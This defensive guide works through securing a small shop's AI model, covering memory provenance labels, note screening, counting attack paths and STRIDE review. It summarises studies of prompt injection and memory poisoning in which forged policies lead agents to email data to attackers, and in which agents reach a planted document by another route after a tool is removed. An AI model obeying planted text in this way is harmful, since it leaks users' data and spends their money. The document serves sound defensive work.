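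Separate stores limit the damage from a bad write. MINJA depends on users sharing a memory. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around separate stores by taking over someone's account, but that is much harder than asking a question. The shop's employees all need the same notes, so one store per customer would make more sense than one per employee. If the program loads only the notes for the customer on order 4417, it won't load the stranger's remark about the bookkeeper, which is in the stranger's own file.

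The drawback is that the assistant can't use what it learns from one customer to help another. If ten customers reported that vinegar ruined their K2, the assistant would treat each report as the first. A second, shared store for lessons about products would solve this, as long as only staff can add to it.

### Labels that survive a summary

The information-flow control labels described earlier would have marked the stranger's email as untrusted. But they protect later sessions only if the program stores them with each note and passes them on to any note made from that note. In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) built a memory that does both.

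Each entry has a digital signature, which proves who wrote it, and a list of its parents, the entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it. A signature alone doesn't help in the shop's case, because the assistant did write the note about the bookkeeper, so the note's signature is valid. The list of parents connects the note to the email.

Every entry *c* has a trust level *t*(*c*), from 0 for fully trusted to 3 for material from outside. Each link from a parent *p* has a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry. The new entry takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

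*t*(*c*) = max { *t*(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

If no parent passes the threshold, *t*(*c*) is 0. Suppose τ is 0.3, and the email, at level 3, influenced the note with weight 0.9. The note is also at level 3, and so is any later summary that draws strongly on it. The assistant can still recall the note and use it to answer a question. But when it tries to send customer data to the address in the note, the program looks up the note's level and blocks the transfer.

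In a scripted test of three kinds of memory attack, all three succeeded with no defence, two succeeded against signatures alone, and none succeeded against the full system. These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they aren't success rates because a script played the agent. A trial with a live model, gpt-5.3-codex, tested whether an outside document summarised in one session could lead the agent to send an email in the next. The agent sent the email in 5 of 20 runs without the defence and in none of 20 with it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 20.

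The labelled system lets an agent do more legitimate work than blunter methods do. Ouyang and Hou compared their system with one that stops attacks by withholding all memories. Both blocked all three attacks, but the labelled system allowed all four harmless uses of memory, while the other allowed none. They also tested 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together, such as paying a bill with a stranger's comment beside it. A rule that blocks any sensitive action when untrusted text is in the context stopped all 13. Checking the source of each of an action's arguments separately, and replacing a suspect value when a trusted record supplied the right one, allowed 9 and still kept out every value the attacker had supplied.

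The weights are the weak point. The simplest method gives every entry in the context a weight of 1. It never loses a label along a recorded chain, but it marks every note from a session that involved an email. A language model can instead estimate each weight, which marks fewer notes but can lose the trail. Suppose its estimates start at 0.9 and shrink by a factor of 0.7 with each successive summary. The fifth link then has weight

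0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22,

which is below 0.3, so the program treats the fifth summary as fully trusted. Raising τ makes this happen sooner, although a higher threshold sounds stricter.

Ouyang and Hou also show that the label disappears if the program fails to record a parent. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded parent, but it also blocked one of the four harmless uses, a direct reminder from the user. As in the earlier designs, a wrong label defeats the protection, so the "Summarize with AI" buttons would bypass it if the program marked everything in the user's box as trusted.

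### Screening and scoring notes

A developer could also inspect each note before saving it, much as the input filter inspects each email. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection filters on memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.67 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless texts. It caught 84.44 per cent of the attacks that contained a recognisable command, but 42.50 per cent of those that only looked like useful information. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help. *MemPoison* also found that defences applied when a memory is written become much less effective once attacks go beyond direct corruption of a memory. Only someone who knows that the shop has no bookkeeper at the stranger's address could tell that the note in the example is false.

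Dong and colleagues had similar problems when they used GPT-4o to detect malicious queries. A prompt written for one medical agent caught 131 of 135 attacks on that agent but none of the 135 on the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 53 of the attacks on the shopping agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries to the medical agent.

Sunil and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no decision about saving an entry with a trust score between 0 and 1, which combined several checks, including a language model's assessment. The system saved only entries whose score met a threshold. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, 54 of them poisoned, and gave each accepted entry a score of 1.0. No threshold could have separated the good entries from the poisoned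 ones, because they had the same score. Both models are old by now, and a newer one might judge better, but attackers can always raise a score based on how plausible a note sounds by writing plausibly.

### Expiry and review

Sunil and colleagues' system also lowered each entry's score with age, so that old entries would eventually be removed. In a simulation with the usual threshold, this removed none of the 54 poisoned entries, which had started with the maximum score. A fixed time limit would be more dependable. If the shop deletes every automatic note after 30 days, the false bookkeeper receives refund confirmations for at most a month. Copies and summaries need the same expiry date as the original note, because otherwise a summary written on day 29 would last another 30 days.

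Expiry deletes true notes along with false ones, and an assistant is less useful if it forgets in May what it learned in April about a faulty batch of kettles. Expiry also does not stop an attacker who can choose when to plant a note. Dong and colleagues point out that a user of a shared agent can plant a record just before the victim asks a question. A short limit would be more effective against the stranger who emailed the shop, who has less control over timing because the note has to survive until somebody makes a refund.

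The owner could also review notes before the assistant uses them. The advantage over approving refunds one at a time is that a single decision covers every later use of a note, but a mistaken decision lasts just as long. The owner of a shop with six employees would probably know whether it has an outside bookkeeper, while a new member of staff might assume that it does.

Reading every note would soon become a chore, so the program could ask for review only when a note contains an email address, a bank account, a web link or a rule about payments. It should show where each note came from, since "from an email by an unknown sender, 3 March" gives the owner a reason to doubt a sentence that otherwise looks like ordinary office knowledge. The assistant could use its other notes, about seals and opening hours, without approval. An attacker could still use these unreviewed notes to mislead it about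 kettles or influence which tools it chooses.

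## How tools, filters and memory interact

The shop's assistant now reads strangers' text, sends email, pays refunds, screens what it reads and keeps notes between sessions. These parts share one context, so the danger of adding one may depend on which others the assistant already has. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write that an agent's attack surface "grows with the product of the additions rather than their sum". They note that a file reader and an email sender are each harmless but together let an attacker steal files, much as in the lethal trifecta. They offer no count or measurement for the claim about growth, but the shop's assistant is small enough to count by hand.

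### Counting the paths

A source is an input that an attacker may be able to write, and a sink is an action that can cause harm when misdirected. A path starts at a source, runs through the model's context and ends at a sink. The assistant has two sources, emails and web pages, and two sinks, `send_email` and `issue_refund`. Text from either source could trigger either action, so there are four paths.

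Memory gives each of those paths a delayed version, in which the text arrives in one session, a note preserves it, and the action follows in a later session. That makes eight. If the shop then connects the courier's `track_parcel` tool, whose description and results are a third source, the total rises to 12. With *S* sources, *K* sinks and *M* separate memories, and at most one memory on each path, the number of paths is

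*N* = *S* × *K* × (1 + *M*).

| Version of the assistant | Sources | Sinks | Memories | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual search only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + reading email and web pages | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + sending email and issuing refunds | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| + memory | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| + the courier's tool | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

The courier's tool raises the number of parts from five to six but the number of paths from eight to 12. If the shop had connected the tool before adding the memory, the tool would have added two paths instead of four, and the memory would have added six. Because the number of paths is a product, the number that a new part adds depends on what the developer has already installed, so a review of the new part alone will miss some of them.

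However, the number of paths multiplies only when the additions are of different kinds. With two sinks and one memory, each further source adds four paths, so growth is linear. The number rises faster when tools are both sources and sinks, as many are. `read_page` sends out a web address, and `track_parcel` sends the courier whatever the model puts in its arguments. Counting both as sinks gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 paths. If each of *n* tools is both a source and a sink, there are *n*² direct paths, so ten such tools have 100.

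The multiplication also depends on the shared context, which lets any source reach any sink. Splitting two sources and two sinks between two assistants with separate contexts, one of each per assistant, would leave two direct paths instead of four.

Public tool collections contain many tools that attackers could combine in this way. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied thefts that chain three legitimate tools: one that reads outside text, one that collects private data and one that sends it away. They examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found 1,062 tools (8.7 per cent) and 370 servers (27.2 per cent) that an attacker could use in such a chain. The attacker they assume cannot compromise any server and does not need to know in advance which tools the victim has connected. Zhao and colleagues conclude that defenders have to examine combinations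 of tools across servers as well as each server alone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' attack surface, notes that attackers in real incidents usually combine weaknesses at several stages rather than relying on a single flaw.

### When the count misleads

In the formula, every source can reach every sink, but a program can rule out some combinations. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) describes a small pilot test of an agent that had only about 2.4 tools available at a time. Planted text achieved the attacker's goal in none of 108 runs, compared with 14.8 per cent of runs in the ordinary setup, mainly because the agent usually couldn't call the tool the attacker needed.

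Limiting the agent to those two or three tools blocks some attack paths, but the component that chooses them can itself be attacked. When a language model chose by reading the tools' descriptions, it made a poisoned tool available in 39 of 39 tasks if the description was insistent enough, and in none if the description was milder. The pilot covered one agent and six tasks, and the same person wrote both the attacks and the defence, so it is better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how much the defence helps.

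Memory can also allow an attack that the developer thought was blocked. Under one arrangement that Meta allows, the assistant reads web pages first and then loses its web and email tools for the rest of the session. If the developer also withdraws `issue_refund`, a hostile page can't trigger a refund during that session. But the assistant may save a note about the page, and that note could trigger a refund in the next session, when the refund tool is available again.

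Open paths also differ in how easy they are to use. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested the same planted text at different points in a task. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 12 of 20 trials at the first tool call, four at the second, two at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. A success rate is therefore specific to the entry point tested, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) recommends varying where the same attack enters. A list of paths is useful for planning such tests, even if the total number of paths means little.

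Adding tools to an agent can make an attack fail if the attacker prepared for fewer tools. In *SEAL* (2026), an attack tuned on an agent with three tools still worked to some extent with four or five, but never with 20. But after the researchers tuned it on larger sets of tools, it succeeded 66.67 per cent of the time with 20.

The number of paths also doesn't measure harm. In the invented scores, `send_email` has a damage potential of 5 and the most permissive `issue_refund` has 10. Six of the 12 paths end at each tool, so weighting the paths by damage potential gives 6 × 5 + 6 × 10 = 90. Fixing the refund's account and amount lowers that tool's score to 3 and the total to 48, while the number of paths stays at 12. The weighted total is calculated as if an attacker used every path, but one who knows the system will choose the path that offers the most for the least effort. A thirteenth path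 that is harder and less rewarding than the rest therefore adds little risk, and closing 11 of the 12 paths may achieve little if the remaining one is easy.

Finally, shrinking the attack surface doesn't always make a system safer. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software, which removes code an attacker could reach but can leave the computer worse protected. It also discusses counting only the parts that attackers have used so far, and warns that attackers may use other parts in future.

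So the claim about products holds for the number of routes open to an attacker when all the parts share a context, but not for risk. The paths are most useful for working out how much a control could cover:

| Control | Paths it lies on, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Screening the employee's typed request | 0 |
| Screening incoming emails | 4 |
| Reviewing notes before the assistant saves them | 6 |
| Limiting `issue_refund` | 6 |

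To stop an attack, a control must lie on the attack's path and be able to block it. One large experiment separates these two requirements.

### A document that takes effect later

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested six defences against the same delayed attack. The agent had a persistent memory, an email tool and a searchable store of company documents. The attacker could place documents in the store but could not touch the agent's instructions, tools or memory.

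Each attack ran over four sessions, and the program wiped the conversation between sessions. In the first, the user asked the agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save them to memory. The search returned a forged policy that required outgoing email to be copied to an outside address. The second and third sessions contained ordinary work. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update. Leong counted an attack as successful if, in any session, the agent sent an email to the attacker's address or sent the sensitive project document to any unauthorised recipient. Every success in the main experiment involved an email to the attacker's address.

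That experiment had 5,040 runs on nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. Half were control runs without a hostile document, and none of these produced a false success. The other half were attack runs, 40 for each model under each of seven conditions, so each rate below for all nine models comes from 360 runs. The last column leaves out two models that behaved differently in later reruns.

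| Defence | What it could inspect or block | Success, nine models | Success, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Relevance filter on the user's request | Only the request, which was harmless | 88.9% | 100% |
| Injection classifier on the user's request | Only the request, which was harmless | 88.9% | 100% |
| The same classifier on retrieved documents | The forged policy, which it never flagged | 88.9% | 100% |
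| Small language model judging retrieved documents | The forged policy, which it never flagged | 88.9% | 100% |
| Hardened instructions | Nothing directly; the model had to obey them | 77.8% | 100% |
| Recall tool removed | The route from memory back to the model | 11.1% | 0% |

Almost every model failed either in all 40 runs or in none, so the averages don't indicate partial success. The figure of 88.9 per cent means that eight of the nine models failed in every run. The rate with no defence was slightly lower, at 88.6 per cent, because one run timed out before the agent could send anything. The filters therefore made no difference.

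### Why five of the six defences failed

The hostile text never passed through the two filters because they checked only the user's request, as `screen_request` does in the shop.

The two filters on retrieved documents were in the right place but too weak. Leong had built the classifier from only 60 examples, and the forged policy resembled a genuine one. The judge was a model with 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and a 7-billion-parameter judge tested later also caught nothing. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the forged policy all 50 times they were shown it and raised no false alarms when shown harmless documents 50 times. But those tests used only one attack and ten harmless documents. Leong also tested these judges on separate documents, not inside a working agent, so a stronger filter looks promising, but the results don't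 establish that it would have stopped the attack.

The hardened instructions told the agent to send email only to addresses the user had given in the current session, and to verify where recalled facts came from. Seven of the nine models followed the stored policy anyway. An eighth had never sent the email, even without a defence. Against the ninth, the attack went from succeeding in all 40 runs to succeeding in none. That change accounts for the whole fall in the attack's overall success rate, from 88.9 to 77.8 per cent, but that model's results later failed to reproduce.

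Stronger models can differ just as sharply. In a separate test, Leong told two OpenAI models not to act on forwarding rules from memory. GPT-5.1 followed the instruction in all 50 runs and GPT-4.1-mini in none. Labelling the recalled text as unvalidated had no effect, and the attack succeeded every time on both models. Nothing forced the models to act on that label, whereas ordinary software enforces the labels in Ouyang and Hou's memory.

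With the recall tool removed, the agent could still save the forged policy and list the names of its stored entries, but it couldn't read their contents. This stopped the attack completely for eight models, without anything having to recognise the attack. It also stops legitimate uses of memory, an effect Leong did not measure. One model, unable to follow its usual procedure, did not attempt the requested email in any of its 40 attack runs.

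### The way round a missing tool

The remaining 11.1 per cent came entirely from the model that had never sent the email when no defence was in place. With the recall tool gone, it searched the document store again, found the forged policy and sent the email in all 40 runs. This result did not reproduce after a restart, but Leong found the same fallback in three other models on Amazon's cloud service. Without the recall tool, the attack succeeded in 39 of 40 runs with Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 with GPT-OSS-120B and 13 of 40 with GLM-5. GPT-OSS-120B reread the document during an ordinary session and sent the email before the final request arrived.

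A further test removed tools one at a time in the last session, to find out which of them carried the attack:

| Tools missing in the last session | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Recall | 74 of 99 | 0 of 95 |
| Recall and the list of entries | 45 of 100 | 17 of 99 |
| Recall and document search | 0 of 285 | 0 of 173 |
| All three | 0 of 253 | 0 of 194 |

In every successful attack without the recall tool, the model had searched the documents during that session. When the model had neither recall nor document search, the attack failed in all 905 runs. The same forged policy could lead to the email tool through either the memory or the document store, so closing one path left the other open.

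When the recall tool stayed in place but returned no results, neither model searched the documents, and all 295 attacks failed. For these two models, this was safer than removing the tool. The effect may not carry over to other tasks. Even GPT-5.1 did not fall back on searching the documents in any of ten runs of another version of the test, in which the recall tool was missing from every session and the final request was worded slightly differently.

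These fallback figures need some caution. In an earlier version of the paper, a programming error made the memory save an entry's name instead of its contents. The corrected version of October 2026 repeats the runs with all tools present but keeps the older runs with tools removed, in which the first session still had the error. The forged policy remained intact in the document store, so the tool logs are good evidence of how the attack got through, but the size of the drop from 50 of 50 to 74 of 99 is less certain.

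For the shop, limiting who can receive email would cover both paths, because memory and documents can cause this theft only through `send_email`. Leong also tested a filter that strips unauthorised addresses from recalled notes. It cut the attack's success rate from 100 per cent to zero on three models, but it didn't inspect documents, so the attacker could still have used them as a fallback.

### Storing and acting come apart

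The nine open-weight models stored the forged policy in every run, so Leong could use them to study only what happens after it is stored. Leong therefore tested 29 hosted models, which their makers run and offer over the internet, with the hostile documents in the store. Four of these models had 40 runs each, and the other 25 had ten each.

Seven of the 29 sent the email in at least nine runs out of ten, 11 sent it less often, and 11 never did. The table shows a selection. Its last column comes from a follow-up in which the user supplied the project news and asked the agent to send the email as well as draft it.

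| Model | Attacker's address in memory | Email sent, asked for a draft | Email sent, asked to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 of 40 | 8 of 40 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 10, all in warnings | 0 of 10 | – |
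| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |

GPT-5.4 had no failures in 40 runs of the first test but failed every run of the follow-up. In the first test, the user asked only for a draft and the model sent no email, so those runs never tested whether it would add the attacker to one. A developer who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe. The follow-up changed both the supplied news and the request to send, so their effects can't be separated. The model itself may also have changed, because the follow-up ran one or two days after the original tests and a provider can change a hosted model at any time.

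What a model wrote in its memory also seemed to matter. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes saved the forged policy as a plain rule, and other times saved a warning, a request to verify it, or nothing about the address. In the follow-up, they sent the email in 11 of the 17 runs with a plain rule and in none of the other 23. This is only a correlation, since a model that is suspicious when it saves a note may also be more careful when it sends an email. Counting calls to the save tool isn't enough, because Gemini 3.7 Flash called it in six of ten runs but never saved the attacker's address.

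*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used separate tasks for storing a planted rule and acting on it. Across four combinations of agent and model, planted rules that had reached memory through outside content changed 59.38 to 76.39 per cent of later decisions. On average, in 55.71 per cent of cases the agent followed the attacker's rule, finished the user's task and showed no odd behaviour in the process. One example is a complete expense summary that names the wrong company for repayment. The first task asked the agent to adopt a working convention, so storing the rule was more natural than storing a chance remark in an email would be.

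Leong's tests also favoured the attacker. The first request told the agent to save any rules it found, and in the main experiment the draft tool's reply prompted the agent to send what it had drafted. The tools were simulated, and the store held only three documents, two of them hostile. Most searches returned all three, whereas a real store might never return the forged policy. Leong chose the nine open-weight models because the attack worked on them, and six belonged to the Qwen family. Since nearly every model gave the same result in all 40 runs, the main experiment is closer to nine observations per defence than to 360. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed against a real company. The evidence about which defences were able to act is much stronger, because it is based on each defence's place in the system and logs of what it did. The experiment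 applied one defence at a time, so it doesn't show how well two of them would work together.

### Records that change the choice of tool

In Leong's attack, the stored note contained a rule about where to send email. A note can also do harm by making a risky tool look like the sensible choice. *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding three false records to a memory that held 300 genuine ones. The false records read like technical facts, incident reports and company policy, and none contained an instruction to call a particular tool. The agent then had to choose between a cautious tool, such as one that inspects a server's logs, and a hazardous but legitimate one, such as one that shuts the server down.

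Across ten models and three sets of tasks, the agent chose the hazardous tool in 50.5 to 85.9 per cent of cases. In tests on four of the models, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 9.9 percentage points when the attacker's records had to enter the memory through ordinary conversation. The success rate was still 43.1 per cent after the memory had grown to 2,000 genuine records. Using a language model to check the memory for suspicious entries reduced the success rate in one setting from 78.6 to 54.9 per cent.

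This kind of attack needs both a memory and a choice of tools. Suppose the shop keeps both `propose_refund`, which adds a line to a list for staff, and `issue_refund`, which pays at once. False notes about long delays and angry customers could lead the assistant to prefer the immediate payment. If the shop offered only `propose_refund`, the assistant would have no more dangerous tool to choose. The path count misses this difference because it records that a note can lead to a refund, but not that a safer tool was available.

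Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could study a copy of the memory software, which is realistic for open-source agents but less so for closed ones. They also tested single choices, so in a longer task a later step or a person might have caught the mistake.

### Instructions in pieces

Each path counted so far starts at one source. An attacker can also split an instruction into parts that look incomplete on their own and rely on the model to put them together. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven models that worked with email, GitHub and Slack. Split instructions succeeded in 61.4 per cent of cases on average, compared with 32.8 per cent for whole instructions improved by the same automated search.

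In those tests, the parts sat far apart in one long piece of outside text. When Lee and colleagues put them in the results of separate tool calls, the average success rate was 40.7 or 47.6 per cent, depending on how much harmless text surrounded them. The rate varied widely between models. With the longer text, it was 96.3 per cent on Ministral-3-14B, 77.8 per cent on GPT-5.1 and zero on GPT-5.6 Luna. The attacker could run the target agent up to 129 times to improve each attack. Without that refinement, a fixed version of the split attack succeeded 5.1 per cent of the time.

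The product is too low if an attack can combine sources. Three sources can contribute alone, in pairs or all at once, which gives seven combinations instead of three. In general, *s* sources give 2*ˢ* − 1 combinations, so each new source roughly doubles the total. Most of these combinations are unlikely, because few attackers will control a shop's inbox messages, a popular web page and a courier's server, but one person can easily send two emails.

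The shop's filter checks each email separately, but an attacker can split instructions across several emails, which is a reason to check the assembled context as well. Lee and colleagues left tests against stronger defences to later work, so it is unknown how much this second check would catch. The check would also have to inspect far more text at once, most of it harmless. The daily refund limit applies regardless of how many messages it took to trigger a payment.

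## A method for examining what each new component trusts

Most additions to the shop's assistant opened attack paths through existing parts, so a developer who examined only the new part would have missed some of those paths. It is safer to ask the same questions about every addition and consider the whole system each time. This review combines data-flow diagrams, a threat checklist called STRIDE, and lists of threats to AI agents published by the security organisation OWASP and in academic surveys. Security teams have used data-flow diagrams and STRIDE for decades, but there is no evidence yet on how well this combination works.

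### Drawing the system

A data-flow diagram shows where information enters a system, where it goes and where it is stored. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* lists four standard elements: processes, data stores, the data flows between them, and "interactors", the people and systems outside. Threat modelling adds a fifth, the trust boundary. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, writes that the company has had documented threat-modelling methods since 1999 and describes the diagram-based version as usable by non-experts.

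A simplified diagram of the shop's assistant fits in a few lines. The arrow `=|=>` marks a flow that crosses a trust boundary:

```
customers    =|=>  read_email    -->   context
web authors  =|=>  read_page     -->   context
courier      =|=>  track_parcel  -->   context
saved notes  =|=>  load_notes    -->   context

context -->  model  =|=>  send_email    =|=>  any address
                    =|=>  issue_refund  =|=>  payment company
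                    =|=>  read_page     =|=>  any website
                    =|=>  track_parcel  =|=>  courier
                    =|=>  save_note     =|=>  saved notes
```

Two of these boundaries are easy to miss. The first surrounds the notes, which sit on the shop's own computer but can end up containing strangers' claims. Wibowo and Polyzos therefore advise treating every memory store as a trust boundary. The second runs between the model and its tools. The model's output depends on everything in the context, though a developer might group the model with the rest of the shop's program. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant with a customer's email in its context could do only what the shop would let that customer do.

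The reviewer should also write down what the review takes for granted. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful model. It assumes that the agent's core program, the computer it runs on and the language model can be trusted. It considers three attackers: one who can only plant content for the agent to read, one who supplies malicious tools, and a legitimate user who tries to reach other users' data. It excludes tampering with the model's weights, flooding the network, and deceiving people outside the system. The shop could adopt the same limits, but a review with these limits would not have covered the fake job interview that helped thieves get in and rob Binance in October 2026, as Muncaster reported.

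### STRIDE

The name STRIDE comes from the initials of six kinds of threat. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, and the examples apply them to the refund tool.

| Threat | Meaning | Example with `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Making a false claim of identity | A line in an email claims to come from the shop's owner |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | The email swaps a customer's account number for another |
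| Repudiation | Denying an action after performing it | A customer denies asking for a refund, and the shop has no record of what prompted it |
| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data | A stranger receives the refund confirmation |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | False requests use up the day's refund limit |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining privileges without authorisation | A customer's text spends the shop's money |

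The reviewer asks which of the six threats could affect each element of the diagram. A table from Shostack's 2014 textbook, reproduced in slides from Rose-Hulman, shows which threats to consider for each type of element. All six apply to processes. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores, and repudiation may also apply to data stores. Spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties.

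For the refund tool, this gives six threats to the tool itself, two to the payment company and three to each of the two flows between them, or 14 in total. Many will turn out not to matter. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* describes a tiny diagram that produces at least 18 threats, many or most of which aren't meaningful.

STRIDE also predates agents. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes it as based on traditional vulnerabilities and says it needs to be extended for AI. When an email triggers a refund, the payment key is valid, the request is well formed and every part of the program works as designed. The problem is that the email led the model to make the call, which a reviewer who checks each element separately could easily overlook.

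### Lists of agent threats

OWASP is a non-profit best known for its lists of security risks in web applications. Its agent document describes 17 threats and begins with questions about the system, such as whether the agent chooses its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. In one scenario, similar to the shop example, an attacker plants a false refund policy in a customer-service system's shared memory, and other agents apply it. Another threat, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", covers attackers who exploit the limited attention of the people who approve actions, which a reviewer would miss if they thought of denial of service only as a problem for computers.

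Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced a shorter list. Six of its ten risks apply directly to the shop's assistant:

- hijacking of the agent's goal
- misuse of legitimate tools
- abuse of identity and privileges
- a compromised supplier
- poisoned memory or context
- exploitation of people's trust in the agent

The other four are unexpected code execution, insecure messages between agents, failures that cascade through automated systems, and rogue agents. The announcement names a real incident for six of the ten, including EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email. These incidents show that such attacks are possible, but not how common they are.

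Academic surveys can show where there are no known defences. Chu sorted 116 papers by seven layers of an agent and four timescales, from attacks that take effect within one call to the model to attacks that build up over many sessions. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and three of those seven had documented attacks. Chu classified all the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, and the search ended in April 2026. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that cross sessions, but MemoryDojo has since begun to fill that gap.

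### Seven questions for any component

The diagram and the lists can produce dozens of threats. Seven questions help a reviewer pick out those that matter for a particular component:

1. Who can write its input? This includes indirect routes, such as a delivery note that a customer types into the order database.
2. What authority does it hold? The answer depends on what its credentials permit, which may be far more than its instructions ask it to do.
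3. What does it keep? Copies and summaries count, and so may deleted items. Wibowo and Polyzos point out that vector databases, a common kind of memory store, often only mark an entry as deleted and remove it later.
4. What does it assume about the components before it? A checker that reads captions relies on the captioner, for example, and Wu and colleagues' edge weights measure how often an attacker can exploit that.
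5. What happens when it fails, and what happens when an attacker fully controls it? For tools, David C suggests assuming that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to them.
6. Which new paths from a source to a sink does it open, and which does it close?
7. Which of its assumptions does code enforce, and which rest on a model's judgement?

For the last question, code enforces an assumption only if ordinary software would stop the harmful action even when the model did everything the attacker wanted. Instructions to the model, trained filters and model-based checkers don't meet that standard. They may work very well, but the developer has to test them against attacks to find out. If a payment service rejects any refund above £200, the developer can check that limit by reading the service's rules and trying to refund £201.

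The path count uses the same standard, so a path is closed only when code closes it. A filter that catches 95 per cent of attacks makes a path harder to use but leaves it open.

### The shop's assistant under review

The table applies the questions to each addition in its most permissive form, without the restrictions suggested in earlier sections. The last column gives the running total of paths, counting `read_page` and `track_parcel` as sinks because both can send data out.

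| Addition | Who can write its input | Authority and storage | If an attacker controls it | What code enforces | What rests on a model's judgement | Paths so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading tools | Anyone who can send an email or post on a web page | Can open any message and request any web address; stores nothing between sessions | Private messages leave inside a web address | The tools can't alter messages or pages | Outside text is information, never a command | 2 |
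| Acting tools | The model, and so anyone whose text it has read | Hold the shop's email and payment credentials | Any payment to any account, any email to anyone | The payment company accepts only a valid key | The recipient, amount, account and reason are right | 6 |
| Filter on incoming email | Anyone who can send an email | Can block a message; holds suspicious ones for staff | Attacks get through, or customers' messages disappear | A blocked message never reaches the model | Whether a message is hostile | 6 |
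| Memory | Anyone whose text appears in a session | Adds text to later sessions; keeps it until someone deletes it | A false rule affects work for months | Nothing | What is worth saving, and whether a saved note is true | 12 |
| Courier's tool | The courier, its data suppliers and anyone who breaks into its systems | Adds text to every context; the courier may keep what it receives | The courier's text redirects other tools and collects customers' messages | Nothing after the owner's approval | The description matters only for parcels | 24 |

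The column on judgement shows that most additions depend on the same judgement by the model. The reading tools, the acting tools, the memory and the courier's tool are safe only if the model keeps treating outsiders' text as information. An attacker who defeats that judgement can use every path. The filter makes a separate judgement, but it covers only email, which is the source for eight of the 24 paths.

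The components also differ in how visible their failures are. If the filter blocked everything, customers would soon complain, but a false note could go unnoticed for months.

### Redesigning it

The developer makes four changes, the first of which is to drop `read_page`. Customers seldom send a link that matters, and anyone can write a web page. Removing the courier's tool instead would have closed just as many paths, since each tool is both a source and a sink, but customers ask about their parcels every day.

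The second change is to label each note by its origin. The program loads notes written by staff into every session. It loads notes derived from outside text only when an employee asks for them, and it then disables every tool that can send or pay until that session ends. Any note saved during such a session is also labeled as derived from outside text. The courier's description is in the context at every call, so a strict program has to give every note the assistant writes that label.

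Next, the developer narrows the refund tool. The program takes the order number from the message the employee selected, reads the amount and the original card from the order record, and applies the daily limit. The model can now decide only whether to make the refund.

Finally, the filter moves from the inbox to the point just before each call to the model. There it inspects all the outside text in the context together, including the courier's description and any instruction an attacker has split between two emails.

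| Version | Sources | Sinks | Can a note trigger an action later? | Paths | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 | Yes | 24 | – |
| Without `read_page` | 2 | 3 | Yes | 12 | The assistant can't read guides that customers mention |
| + labelled notes | 2 | 3 | No | 6 | It can't act on what it learned from earlier emails unless staff have written it down |
| + narrower refund tool | 2 | 3 | No | 6 | Staff handle partial refunds and expired cards |
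| + filter before each model call | 2 | 3 | No | 6 | Replies take longer, and there are probably more false alarms |

Removing `read_page` is credited with closing 12 paths partly because the developer did it before labelling the notes. In the reverse order, labelling the notes would have closed 12 paths and removing `read_page` only six. The last two changes close no paths, but they are still worthwhile because the narrower refund tool can no longer pay a stranger and the filter now covers all six remaining paths.

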